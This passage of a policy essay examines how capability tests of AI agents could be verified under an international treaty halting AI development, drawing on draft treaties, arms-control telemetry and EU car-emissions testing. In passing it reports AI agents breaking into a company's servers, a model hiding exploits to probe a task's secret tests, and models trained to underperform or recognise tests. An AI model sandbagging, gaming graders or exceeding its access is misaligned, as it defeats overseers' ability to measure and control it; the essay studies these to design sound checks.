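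Some proposals come closer to a capability trigger. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattacks reaches a set level on "some objective benchmark". Baker takes no position on whether the rule is wise, and the example does not specify how testers would get the model to show that skill. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts. The two countries would verify the pause by declaring their compute, counting chips and auditing data centres.

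### What Article XIII would do with test results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published the full text of an example treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.

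Article XIII lets the coalition's technical body require tests of new models. Its officials would choose the methods and run the tests at the body's own facilities or at monitored data centres. The results would inform decisions on whether to revise the agreement's compute limits and research restrictions. A high score could therefore lead to a lower training limit for everyone, but it would not oblige the developer to stop. The draft comes closest to a capability-based halt in Article IV. According to MIRI's *Summary*, that article lets the technical body request checkpoint data during a monitored run and pause the run if it considers the findings alarming.

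A party that wanted to keep the limits unchanged would still gain from weak tests, but it would have less opportunity to arrange them than a developer testing its own model, because the technical body chooses the set-up.

Scher and colleagues also want the technical body to follow progress in elicitation, because new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on a critical measure. Lowering the training limit would not help then, because the model would already exist. The body would have to restrict how people used it, and according to the draft's commentary, verifying what an existing AI is doing is much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one.

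On a literal reading, Article XIII covers only models that developers create through declared training within the limits. It would not cover the strongest models that existed when the agreement took effect until someone trained them further. A new prompting method would matter most for those models.

The draft's restrictions on research could also make good tests harder to run. They cover research that would significantly raise general AI capabilities, which, according to the commentary, includes research on the algorithms used when a model runs. A tester looking for a much better scaffold might therefore need an exemption. Fine-tuning to check for sandbagging should fit easily within the compute limits. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 6% of the monitoring threshold.

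*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, treats prompting differently. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters. If its research restrictions follow that definition, outsiders could legally keep finding better prompts and scaffolds, and testers would have to keep up.

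Leaving test methods to a technical body has a clear advantage because the body can update a token budget or a reference scaffold without a treaty amendment. However, it also means the drafts do not define an adequate test.

### Proving that the tester has the right model

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out three conditions for one state to be able to rely on a test of another state's model. The tester must have the right model, both sides must be able to keep their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. They assume that the inspected state has large resources and may be trying to cheat.

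Cryptography can help with the first condition. During the test, the chip calculates a hash of the model's weights and the code that runs it. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The chip signs the hash with a private key to show that the hash came from that chip. Inspectors then compare it with hashes from the chips the developer uses to run the model. To link the model to a declared training run, they can also rerun part of the training and check that it produces the same weights.

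An exact match can fail for innocent reasons, such as the developer optimising the code to run more cheaply. A signed history of the model's versions could show that the model in use differs only slightly from the one tested. But small changes can matter a great deal, since a few training examples were enough to unlock hidden ability in several of the sandbagging experiments.

Hashes also cannot reveal a stronger model that the developer never declared. Baker found a similar weakness in the early system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that a country is using far more capable AI than it has submitted. They acknowledge that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. A halt agreement would therefore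 also need to monitor the chips that a hidden model would run on.

If the developer runs the tests, inspectors can repeat some of them. Repeating 59 randomly chosen runs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, assuming the developer has falsified 5% of its records and rerunning an honest record reproduces it exactly. If the outputs vary between runs, inspectors can compare only the success rates. With the 186 runs from METR's long tasks, only a gap of about 10 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance. If an agent with b = 1 appeared to pass 40% of runs at its true horizon instead of 50%, its measured horizon would be a third shorter, so this check could miss a substantial understatement.

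### Protecting the weights and the tasks

The developer needs to protect the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model, and the tester needs to keep the tasks secret, because a developer who had seen them could train the model to fail them.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields its contents even from the machine's owner and lets outsiders verify which code it is running. Both sides would approve the test program in advance. The developer would load the encrypted weights, the tester would load the encrypted tasks, and the program would output only the agreed results.

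When Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, Nvidia's version for its H100 chips worked with only one chip at a time, while the largest models run across many. Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state could attempt on chips in its own data centre. A state that extracted a chip's private key could sign false hashes.

Horizon tests are also poorly suited to a sealed program. The tester has to repair faults, adjust the scaffold, read transcripts for cheating and perhaps fine-tune the model. Each step requires putting new code in or getting more information out. Scher and Thiergart note that tests of this kind would make a trusted execution environment much more complex, and suggest that inspectors might instead work in a mutually trusted data centre.

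The tests could run at a site that both sides trust not to leak their secrets and where the developer cannot fake the results. The site could rely on staff with little outside contact and a strict limit on outgoing data. For example, a trillion weights of one byte each take up a terabyte. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying them out would take 1,000 days, but a thousand transcripts of four megabytes each could leave in four days. The tester could therefore bring out a full record of the test while the weights stayed inside.

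The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how feasible each mechanism was in November 2024 and how long it would take to develop.

| Mechanism | What it would provide | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | A claim that others can check | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Evidence of hidden models or false reports | High | Under 1 year |
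| Signed history of model versions | Proof that the tested and deployed models are closely related | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Matching hashes from trusted execution environments | Proof that they are the same model | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Tests inside a trusted execution environment | Secrecy for the weights and tasks | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Secrecy, with room for a more flexible test | Medium | 1–6 years |
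| Proof of sufficient elicitation | Assurance that the model was not holding back | Medium | 1–5 years |

On these estimates, only the reports, whistleblower programmes and interviews were close to ready. Inspectors could also watch the developer's tests in person, which needs no new technology but could expose secrets. Only two years have passed, less than the longer estimates allow, and all the estimates depend on someone doing the work. Scher and Thiergart thought a government that prioritised these mechanisms could have basic versions within months and sturdier ones within a few years.

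The last mechanism matters most for under-elicitation, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. Without it, secure hardware could prove only that a test had run as agreed, whether its token budget was 2.5 million or 50 million.

### Missile telemetry and test transcripts

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it to reduce their long-range nuclear forces. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's rules on missile tests as a precedent for Article XIII.

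During a test flight, a missile's sensors send measurements, known as telemetry, to the ground. START I required each side to give the other almost all of this data, along with any playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret the recordings. The data helped to show whether the missile's performance complied with the treaty.

For an AI test, the equivalent would be the full transcripts, including tool output and token counts. The scaffold code, task instructions and scoring program would take the place of the playback equipment. Specialists from the other side could use all of this to check whether a token limit had ended a run, whether a tool had failed and whether the tester had counted cheating consistently. They could also recalculate the horizon under different scoring rules.

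The comparison is limited because a test inside a data centre gives off far fewer signals than a missile flight. Baker notes that the two countries also tracked each other's missile flights by radar, so each could check the telemetry against an independent source. For an AI test, the other side would need signed records from trusted hardware, or inspectors in the room, to know that the transcripts were genuine and complete.

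Engineers can also use measurements of a missile's engines and weight to estimate how it would perform on flights it never made. A transcript of an AI agent's failed run may show an obvious fault, but nobody can calculate from it what the model would have done with a better scaffold.

Transcripts are also more useful to a rival than a score. They contain the test tasks, and a successful run on a 40-hour task could serve as a demonstration for training another model. Companies already worry about giving rivals this kind of advantage. Anthropic told METR that its redactions from the October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

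One compromise would let the other side's specialists read transcripts at the test site without taking copies. The MIRI draft suggests a similar arrangement for training data, which the technical body's staff could review in person at the developer's facility.

The draft is unclear about who would see transcripts. Under Article XIII, the body may give the parties a summary of the results. But Article X requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance. If Article XIII takes priority, neither country could check the other's tests for weak elicitation. If Article X does, both would receive material that could help them build stronger models.

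### Who should run the test

The developer knows its model best but benefits from a low score. Scher and Thiergart say a self-reported result provides very little confidence on its own. It could still be a useful starting point, as in nuclear treaties in which each side declared its weapons and the other verified the declaration.

A national government can compel a company to hand over tools and records, and some governments have skilled testers, such as AISI. A government is therefore well placed to catch a company that is hiding its cheating from the government. But its tests offer other countries little assurance if it wants the company to continue cheating, and Scher and Thiergart expect states to be involved in future major AI projects.

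A rival state would work hardest to get a high score. Its testers would look for broken tools, ask for more tokens and challenge every doubtful failure. They might also favour scoring rules that exaggerated the horizon, and direct access would give them a chance to steal the model. Scher and Thiergart mention stealing a model through cyber espionage as one way for a state to test it. It would be safer for the rival to supply scaffolds and prompts for someone else to run, so that it could try to beat the developer's score without access to the weights.

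An international body is the most acceptable choice to run the test, but its independence depends on who controls it. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China govern by consensus. Either can veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block a larger token budget or a new reference scaffold. Inspections of suspected secret sites also need consensus, so the country under suspicion could refuse one.

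If Anyone Builds It proposes an agency with a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council would approve inspections and make most other decisions by majority vote, so no single country could block a change to the tests. But the leading AI powers might refuse to join an agreement that let other countries vote to stop their AI development.

Any such body would also need people skilled at elicitation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers between them, and many people with the right experience presumably still work there.

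Delay is also a problem. The MIRI draft gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge questions about its compliance and five days to clarify. That is enough time to hand over existing transcripts, but not to run a new horizon test. Gan models a pause in which each country must have time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. The available response time shrinks as compute grows, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. If the parties first had to complete a two-month test, the agreement would stop being sustainable after roughly ten or eleven months. Gan's inputs are illustrative, but the result shows why parties would need recent test results on file before a dispute began.

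### Access inside companies in October 2026

Testers also depend on staff to tell them about better tools or stronger internal models. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers shows how risky such conversations can be. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

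The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

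OpenAI has not given a more specific reason, so the public evidence does not show which account is right. In either case, the company decided what its staff could tell an outside evaluator and could dismiss them for getting it wrong. Other employees may now be more cautious.

The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers from dismissal, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented them from reporting, and offer them asylum. But these protections cover reports of treaty violations and serious dangers. An engineer who told a tester that a better scaffold existed might not be reporting a violation or a danger, so a treaty would also need to protect ordinary cooperation with testers.

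On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, and wanted to close the gap between what it knew about its systems and what evaluators knew. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

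This access has already produced a finding that would matter under a halt agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, which is about how long the frontier task horizon takes to double at the current rate of progress.

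In September, after Anthropic first promised such access, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, citing its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. A treaty could make access compulsory, which would answer the objection about authority, but its parties would still have to find enough testers without close ties to the companies.

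Governments have not yet agreed to anything that strong. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

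## Weak test set-ups in car emissions rules

Europe's experience with car emissions rules shows how companies behaved when they benefited from low readings and controlled much of the test. In 2009 the European Union set mandatory limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. The official figures came from a laboratory procedure, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The UK's Committee on Climate Change (2015) noted that manufacturers mainly ran the test themselves and that nobody officially rechecked the results in real-world conditions.

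### How the old test worked

The test began on a track. A driver took the car up to a speed such as 130 km/h, put it into neutral and let it slow down, while engineers timed its fall through a series of set speeds. From these times they calculated the road load, the resistance that the car has to overcome on the road:

F = m × Δv/Δt

Here m is the car's mass, Δv is a small drop in speed and Δt is the time that drop takes. If a 1,500 kg car takes 10 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h, the resistance at about 100 km/h is 417 newtons. If tyres with less rolling resistance increase that time to 11 seconds, the resistance falls by 9% to 379 newtons.

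The car then went onto laboratory rollers, which technicians set to reproduce the road load. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes while instruments measured the exhaust. If the rollers resisted too little, the engine burned less fuel than it would on a road. The International Council on Clean Transportation is a non-profit research group that has tracked official and real-world emissions since 2012. Its *Official vs. real-world road-load parameters in EU vehicle efficiency testing* (2016) points out that manufacturers rarely repeated the track test while a model was in production, so one favourable result could lower the model's official emissions for years.

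### Permitted choices that lowered the reading

The rules left many details open. For the track test, manufacturers could choose and prepare the tyres, pick a favourable track and wait for good weather. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2012) gives further examples, such as adjusting the wheel alignment and keeping the car warm before the laboratory test. Manufacturers could also charge the battery beforehand, so that the engine used less fuel to generate electricity. *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) adds special driving techniques, tolerances in the laboratory instruments and pre-production parts that differed from those in the cars on sale.

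By one estimate, slack in the laboratory stage explained more than half of the gap between official and real-world emissions in 2014, and slack in the road-load stage explained about a quarter. Most of the rest came from technologies that did better in the test than on the road, and from equipment such as air conditioning that was off during the test.

Independent retests support the view that manufacturers used this slack. When TNO (2016) arranged tests under the official procedure, the results differed from the official values by 20 g/km, about a sixth of the average official value for new cars that year. This difference comes from the roller tests alone and excludes any effect of favorable road loads.

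The ICCT compared official road loads for 19 car models with measurements by independent laboratories, and the official value was too low for every model. Using realistic road loads raised the CO2 figures by 7.2% on average. For models also sold in the United States, the difference was only 1.8% when the comparison used official American road loads. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) retests cars, publishes their road loads and has fined manufacturers heavily for unrealistic ones. In Europe these figures were confidential, and four of the six national authorities that the ICCT approached refused to provide them or did not reply.

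### The gap from 2001 to 2017

*From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a later edition of the same series, compared official values with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real-world emissions were about 8% above the official values for cars from 2001 and 39% above for cars from 2017.

Average official emissions fell from 170 to 119 g/km over this period, while the estimated real-world average fell only from 182 to 163. More than 60% of the reported reduction therefore did not occur on the road. Weak testing made emissions look lower than they were and also made them appear to fall faster. AISI similarly found that a small token budget distorted the apparent rate of progress in cyber horizons, in that case making growth look slower.

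Many of the records came from volunteers, who may not be typical drivers. But a German survey designed to be representative gave similar results, and a constant bias could not explain a growing gap. The gap also tended to jump when manufacturers introduced a new generation of a model, which fits with their getting better at preparing cars for the test.

The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions stopped growing after 2015. Manufacturers had met their 2015 target two years early and did not face the next one until 2020, so they had less reason to push test readings down. They may also have run out of loopholes in the test rules to exploit, or become more cautious as outsiders paid more attention.

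### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen cheated in a different way, with software in some of its diesel cars that detected an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. This concealed emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage health, rather than CO2. American law calls such a system a defeat device and bans it.

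Repeating the official test could not have exposed the software, because the software would have responded the same way each time. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, instead fitted diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. In May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a second had emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had met it in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone did not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

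Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator still found high emissions on the road in further tests. In September 2015 the company admitted using a defeat device, and the EPA made the case public. *Road Tested*, a later comparison of laboratory and road emissions, reports 590,000 affected cars in the United States.

Weak test set-ups and defeat devices call for different checks. A manufacturer that charged the battery before a test or chose tyres with low rolling resistance changed the test conditions, and an independent laboratory could find the effect by repeating the test with ordinary settings. A defeat device changed the car's behaviour during tests, so investigators had to measure the car when its software did not detect a test. In a test of an AI agent's task horizon, a small token budget resembles the charged battery, and a model trained to underperform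 on tests resembles the defeat device. A second tester with a larger budget would expose the effect of the small budget, but might get the same low score from a model trained to underperform.

Investigators can also repeat the official pattern of speeds outside the laboratory. The UK government's testing programme did this on a test track and found higher nitrogen oxide emissions than in the laboratory. An AI inspector could similarly place the same tasks in what looks like ordinary work, though a model might still recognise them.

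### The new test and its effects

From September 2017 the EU phased in the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a longer and more varied driving pattern than the NEDC. *From NEDC to WLTP* (Tsiakmakis, Fontaras and colleagues, 2017) lists other changes, including new rules for the car's mass, road load, temperature and preparation, and a correction for changes in the battery's charge.

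Cars registered in 2018 show its effect most clearly, because the ICCT could compare the same year's cars with official values from both tests. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports a gap of 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. The table shows the gap over time for cars other than plug-in hybrids. The 2001 and 2017 rows come from the earlier study, which also included a small number of plug-in hybrids.

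| Year of car | Official test | Source of real-world data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2001 | NEDC | Drivers, fleets and road tests | 8% |
| 2017 | NEDC | Drivers, fleets and road tests | 39% |
| 2018 | NEDC | German drivers | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | German drivers | 8% |
| 2023 | WLTP | German drivers | 12% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Fuel meters in cars | 19% |

The gap has started to grow again, but how fast is uncertain. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), which also used German drivers' records, put the gap at 14.1% for cars from 2022. The 2026 study changed the factors for converting fuel into CO2 and the rules for excluding implausible records, and found a gap of only 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023. The fuel meters give higher figures, probably because they cover more company cars, which tend to have larger gaps.

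A strict test procedure can still give a poor result if it rests on a wrong assumption, as happened with plug-in hybrids. Their official emissions values depend on how much people are expected to drive on electricity, and the WLTP assumed far too much. Real-world emissions were 265% above the official values for plug-in hybrids from 2021 and 401% above for those from 2023. Careful testing could not have corrected this, because the error was in the formula that combined the test results.

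Partly as a result, average official emissions from all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated real-world emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the real-world fall was only 1%.

Regulators also added three kinds of check outside the original test. On-road tests of nitrogen oxide emissions, using portable equipment, became part of the approval process. These tests use the method that exposed Volkswagen. They set no limit for CO2, so the CO2 figures above cannot show how well they work. National authorities must now test cars already in use to verify their official CO2 values, according to the European Commission. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have also had to record their fuel consumption and distance, which gave Díaz and colleagues data on almost 8 million cars.

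The Commission must use these records to assess a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030. The ICCT proposes lowering a manufacturer's future targets in proportion to any growth in its gap. Individual corrections would be fairer than a single one for the whole industry, which would penalise the companies with the most realistic values. Average gaps for 2021 to 2023 ranged from about 10% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat.

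### A reason to declare high values

The changeover briefly gave manufacturers the opposite incentive. CO2 targets stayed on the NEDC scale until 2021, and a computer model translated each WLTP result into an NEDC value. Tsiakmakis and colleagues explain that regulators would then derive each manufacturer's new target from its results for 2020:

new target = WLTP average in 2020 × (old target / NEDC average in 2020)

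Suppose a manufacturer exactly met its old target of 95 g/km in 2020, and the same cars averaged 115 g/km on the new test. Its new target would be 115 g/km. If it could declare 120 g/km instead, its target would be 120 g/km, and the next year it could declare the true value and be 5 g/km below its limit without improving any cars. Basing the target on measured values instead of declared ones makes this harder, but a manufacturer that runs its own test can still choose settings that raise the measurement.

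Converting the targets from the old test, the NEDC, to the new one could also preserve the old test's slack. In 2015 Tietge and colleagues estimated that 95 g/km on the old test was equivalent to 100 to 102 g/km on the new one, and warned that a more generous conversion would reward manufacturers for exploiting the NEDC. Tsiakmakis and colleagues found that the ratio of new to old test results averaged 1.21 for cars with combustion engines, which would convert 95 g/km to 115. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference of 13 to 15 g/km only roughly indicates how much slack could remain.

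The parties to a halt treaty would face this problem whenever testers replaced their task suite. Some models' measured horizons changed by more than half when METR moved to a larger suite, so the parties would have to convert the treaty's threshold to match the new suite. Suppose the old threshold was eight hours, and a reference model scored four hours on the old suite and six on the new one. The converted threshold would be 12 hours. A developer that tested the same model with a better scaffold only on the new suite might score eight hours there and raise the threshold to 16. An independent tester could prevent this by running the reference models on both suites with the same strong set-up.

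### What carries over to horizon tests

Fixing the settings narrows the gap a great deal, as the fall from 30% to 8% shows, but companies or circumstances can open a new one. In 2016, the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism recommended a formal review of the WLTP every five years (*Closing the gap between light-duty vehicle real-world CO2 emissions and laboratory testing*). That would be far too slow for AI agents, because the frontier horizon would double more than 16 times between reviews at the current rate.

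Regulators also need to look at the settings together. Many of the choices that lowered measured car emissions were small, and an inspector might have accepted each one on its own. In a horizon test, three choices that each shortened the measured horizon by a third would together shorten it by about 70% if their effects were independent, a reduction equivalent to more than six months of progress.

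Independent retesting and publication probably explain much of the difference between European and American road loads, though the comparison covers few models and their rules differ in other ways. The American test was still unrealistic despite retesting. According to ICCT (2017) figures converted to a common scale, real-world emissions from new American cars were about 31% above official values, compared with 37% in the EU. Similarly, a second tester of an AI agent can confirm that the first followed the procedure, but if the procedure allows too few tokens, both will report a horizon that is too short.

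Comparing test results with ordinary use is harder for AI agents than for cars. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of CO2 whatever the car's software does, so a fuel meter gives a good measure of what the regulation is meant to limit. Nothing that an AI agent consumes in ordinary work converts into a task horizon in the same way. The car rules also deal with average emissions, whereas a halt treaty would deal with the most a model can do, which the model's users may never ask for.

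Evidence from use could therefore raise a measured horizon but not confirm a low one. If customers regularly had an agent complete week-long projects, an official horizon of eight hours would be hard to believe. If they didn't, the reason might be that they used small budgets or gave it short tasks. A password-locked model would look weak in both the test and ordinary use until somebody entered the password, so comparing the two would reveal no gap.

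Regulators can also buy a car from a showroom without telling the manufacturer, but a developer's strongest model may run only on its own servers. The nearest equivalent to a fuel meter would be the developer's logs of internal use. These could show that staff gave agents longer tasks, better scaffolds or larger budgets than the official test allowed, but the developer would control them unless inspectors could record that use themselves.

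## A minimum elicitation clause for a halt agreement

The clause below combines METR's guidelines, the EU code, AISI's work on token budgets and the experiments on hidden ability. No treaty, draft or company policy contains it, and several of its numbers are only proposals. It assumes the parties have already agreed on the tasks, how long each one takes a person, the success rate and the halt threshold.

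Most of the requirements matter only when the measured horizon is low. An agent that completes long tasks without cheating has shown that it can do them, however small its budget, so a tester can stop once the result is over the limit. A tester who reports a low horizon must show that the set-up was strong enough to reveal a higher one.

### Seven requirements

1. Scaffold and tools. Testers run the agent in a reference scaffold and in the developer's best one, and count the higher horizon. Both scaffolds need a command line, a way to manage long contexts and a display of the tokens left. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold once gave less than half the horizon that METR got with another. That measurement supports testing two scaffolds, but the list of tools is a judgement.
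2. Token budget. Each run starts with enough tokens for tasks at the threshold. Testers then keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than two percentage points to the success rate on those tasks, or until a run costs as much as paying an expert to do the work. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measured that effect, but the two-point mark and the cost ceiling are judgements.
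3. Runs and selection. Testers make six full-length runs of every task, average them and report them all, including runs from any test they abandoned. If the parties prefer best-of-k, they must say so when they set the threshold, because the same runs can then give a horizon about twice as long. That estimate comes from METR's data on one model, and six runs is METR's current practice.
4. Cheating. Testers calculate the horizon with cheating counted as failure and again with it counted as success. If the two results fall on different sides of the limit, testers repair the affected tasks and rerun them within 30 days. Cheating hides whether the agent could have done the work honestly. METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol show why both figures matter, while the deadline is a judgement.
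5. Access. Testers receive the exact checkpoint under review, a version without refusals and the model's raw reasoning. They may also fine-tune the model, measuring it at several points during the training. Fine-tuning is the best available check on deliberate underperformance, and METR expects small amounts of it to remove most refusals. The experiments used mainly small models and short tasks, so relying on it for week-long tasks takes judgement.
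6. Retesting and margin. Every new set of weights that staff or customers use gets a short screening test, and the full test takes place every six months. The halt begins when the measured horizon reaches half the threshold. This margin allows for better scaffolds and cheaper tokens after the test. The factor of two is a judgement, informed by one year of METR's scaffold work.
7. Disclosure. Testers publish the horizon at every budget, the scaffold version, the scoring rule, all limits on tokens, steps, time and spending, and the share of runs that hit a limit. Inspectors from the other parties read the full transcripts at the test site. As AISI points out, readers who do not know the limits cannot tell a weak model from a tight test. Where to draw the line between public and confidential material is a judgement.

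The two-point mark in the second requirement is fairly strict. For an agent with a slope of b = 1, a two-point gain lengthens a 50% horizon by about 8% and an 80% horizon by about 14%. If 50 tasks near the threshold are run six times each, two points is six runs out of 300.

Disclosure should also cover the analysis code. When METR corrected one mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, which help show whether human completion time is a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI.

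The clause cannot remove every source of error. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the proposed margin. The parties can at least agree on the times before testing begins, so that nobody can revise them after seeing an unwelcome result.

### Why the requirements depend on one another

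A plateau proves only that the budget was large enough for the scaffold in use, and a better scaffold can reveal much more ability. Suppose a model's success rate in a poor scaffold levels off at 30% after 5 million tokens. In a better scaffold, the same model also reaches 30% at 5 million tokens but gains five percentage points with each further doubling of the budget, reaching about 47% at 50 million.

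McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold, so they treat their results as a lower bound. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain from larger budgets depended on the scaffold and how much on the model.

Even with a good scaffold, a model's performance may reach a plateau that somebody later overcomes. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), current techniques for using inference compute, the computing power used to run models, often reach plateaus that more compute alone cannot overcome. Getting past them takes substantial research and engineering, which companies are already doing.

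Refusals can also flatten the curve, because a model that declines a task at the first step will decline it whatever the token budget. Testers should remove refusals and repair faulty tools before looking for a plateau. After fine-tuning, they should check the curve again in both scaffolds, because training on examples from one scaffold may make the model worse in the other.

Allowing several submissions can help an honest agent correct its work, but it also gives a dishonest one more chances to probe the scorer. For example, METR (2026) reports that Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. If cheating counts as failure, allowing more submissions could shorten the measured horizon.

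A treaty tester would need to test the strongest settings together, because the separate experiments do not show how much several weak settings would lower a horizon in combination. METR's largest gap between scaffolds was a factor of 2.7, and AISI's gap between token budgets was a factor of seven. If these effects were independent, a poor scaffold and a small budget together would reduce a measured horizon of eight hours to 25 minutes. If they overlapped completely, because both caused the same runs to fail, it would fall to about 69 minutes. The figures come from different models and tasks, so the true effect could be outside that range.

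### A second team paid to beat the result

Inspectors can check whether the first team followed these rules, but they may not know what they would find with a better test. A halt agreement could require the second team METR suggests whenever a developer wants to use a low horizon to justify continuing.

The second team would receive the same checkpoint, along with the first team's scaffold and all of the first team's transcripts. It would have a month and at least the same compute budget. It would earn a fixed fee, plus a bonus that grew with any improvement it achieved. The developer would have no say in choosing the team or setting its pay.

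If the second team at least doubled the horizon, the original report would be void and the model would count as untested, even if both results were below the limit. This is because a horizon that doubles after one month of outside work might rise a good deal more after another. A smaller improvement would replace the first result.

Chance would seldom produce a gap that large. If the standard error of the difference between two equally good tests is a factor of 1.4, the second result will be at least double the first about 2% of the time. A team that tried five set-ups on the test tasks and reported the best could raise that chance to about 10%. The team should therefore choose its set-up on development tasks and use the test tasks only once.

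The bonus could tempt the second team to overfit its scaffold or fine-tuning to the tasks. METR treats a much higher score on development tasks than on test tasks as a possible sign of overfitting. Someone independent of both teams should keep the test tasks secret and do the scoring, so that the second team cannot earn a bonus by encouraging the agent to cheat.

A lazy or bribed team could also fail to find an improvement. The organisers could occasionally give the team a password-locked model, whose hidden ability they already know, to see whether the team can recover that ability. METR also proposes comparing testers' projections with how the model later performs. Teams whose results repeatedly proved too low could lose the right to test.

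Even if both teams report a low horizon, they may have missed the same method. The second team is most useful for catching ordinary weak testing, because it has a reason to look for tools, tokens and prompts that the first team had an incentive to leave out.

### An eight-hour threshold on cyber tasks

Suppose a treaty sets a halt threshold of eight hours on the 80% horizon for cyber tasks. With a safety margin of two, a measured horizon of four hours triggers the halt. A party tests its leading model with 2.5 million tokens per run and truthfully reports a horizon of about two hours.

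The published token limit gives inspectors a reason to check the capability curve. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or more than five points per doubling. This curve would fail the two-point test, and inspectors could reject the report without proving that the party meant to mislead them.

The testers would then have to raise the budget. At the frontier, AISI estimated horizons of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon grows at a steady rate between those points, each doubling of the budget lengthens it by about 57%. The table's estimates for budgets between those two are based on that assumption.

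| Tokens per run | 80% horizon | Outcome without a margin | Outcome with a margin of two |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | Continue | Continue |
| 5 million | 3.1 hours | Continue | Continue |
| 10 million | 4.9 hours | Continue | Halt |
| 20 million | 7.7 hours | Continue | Halt |
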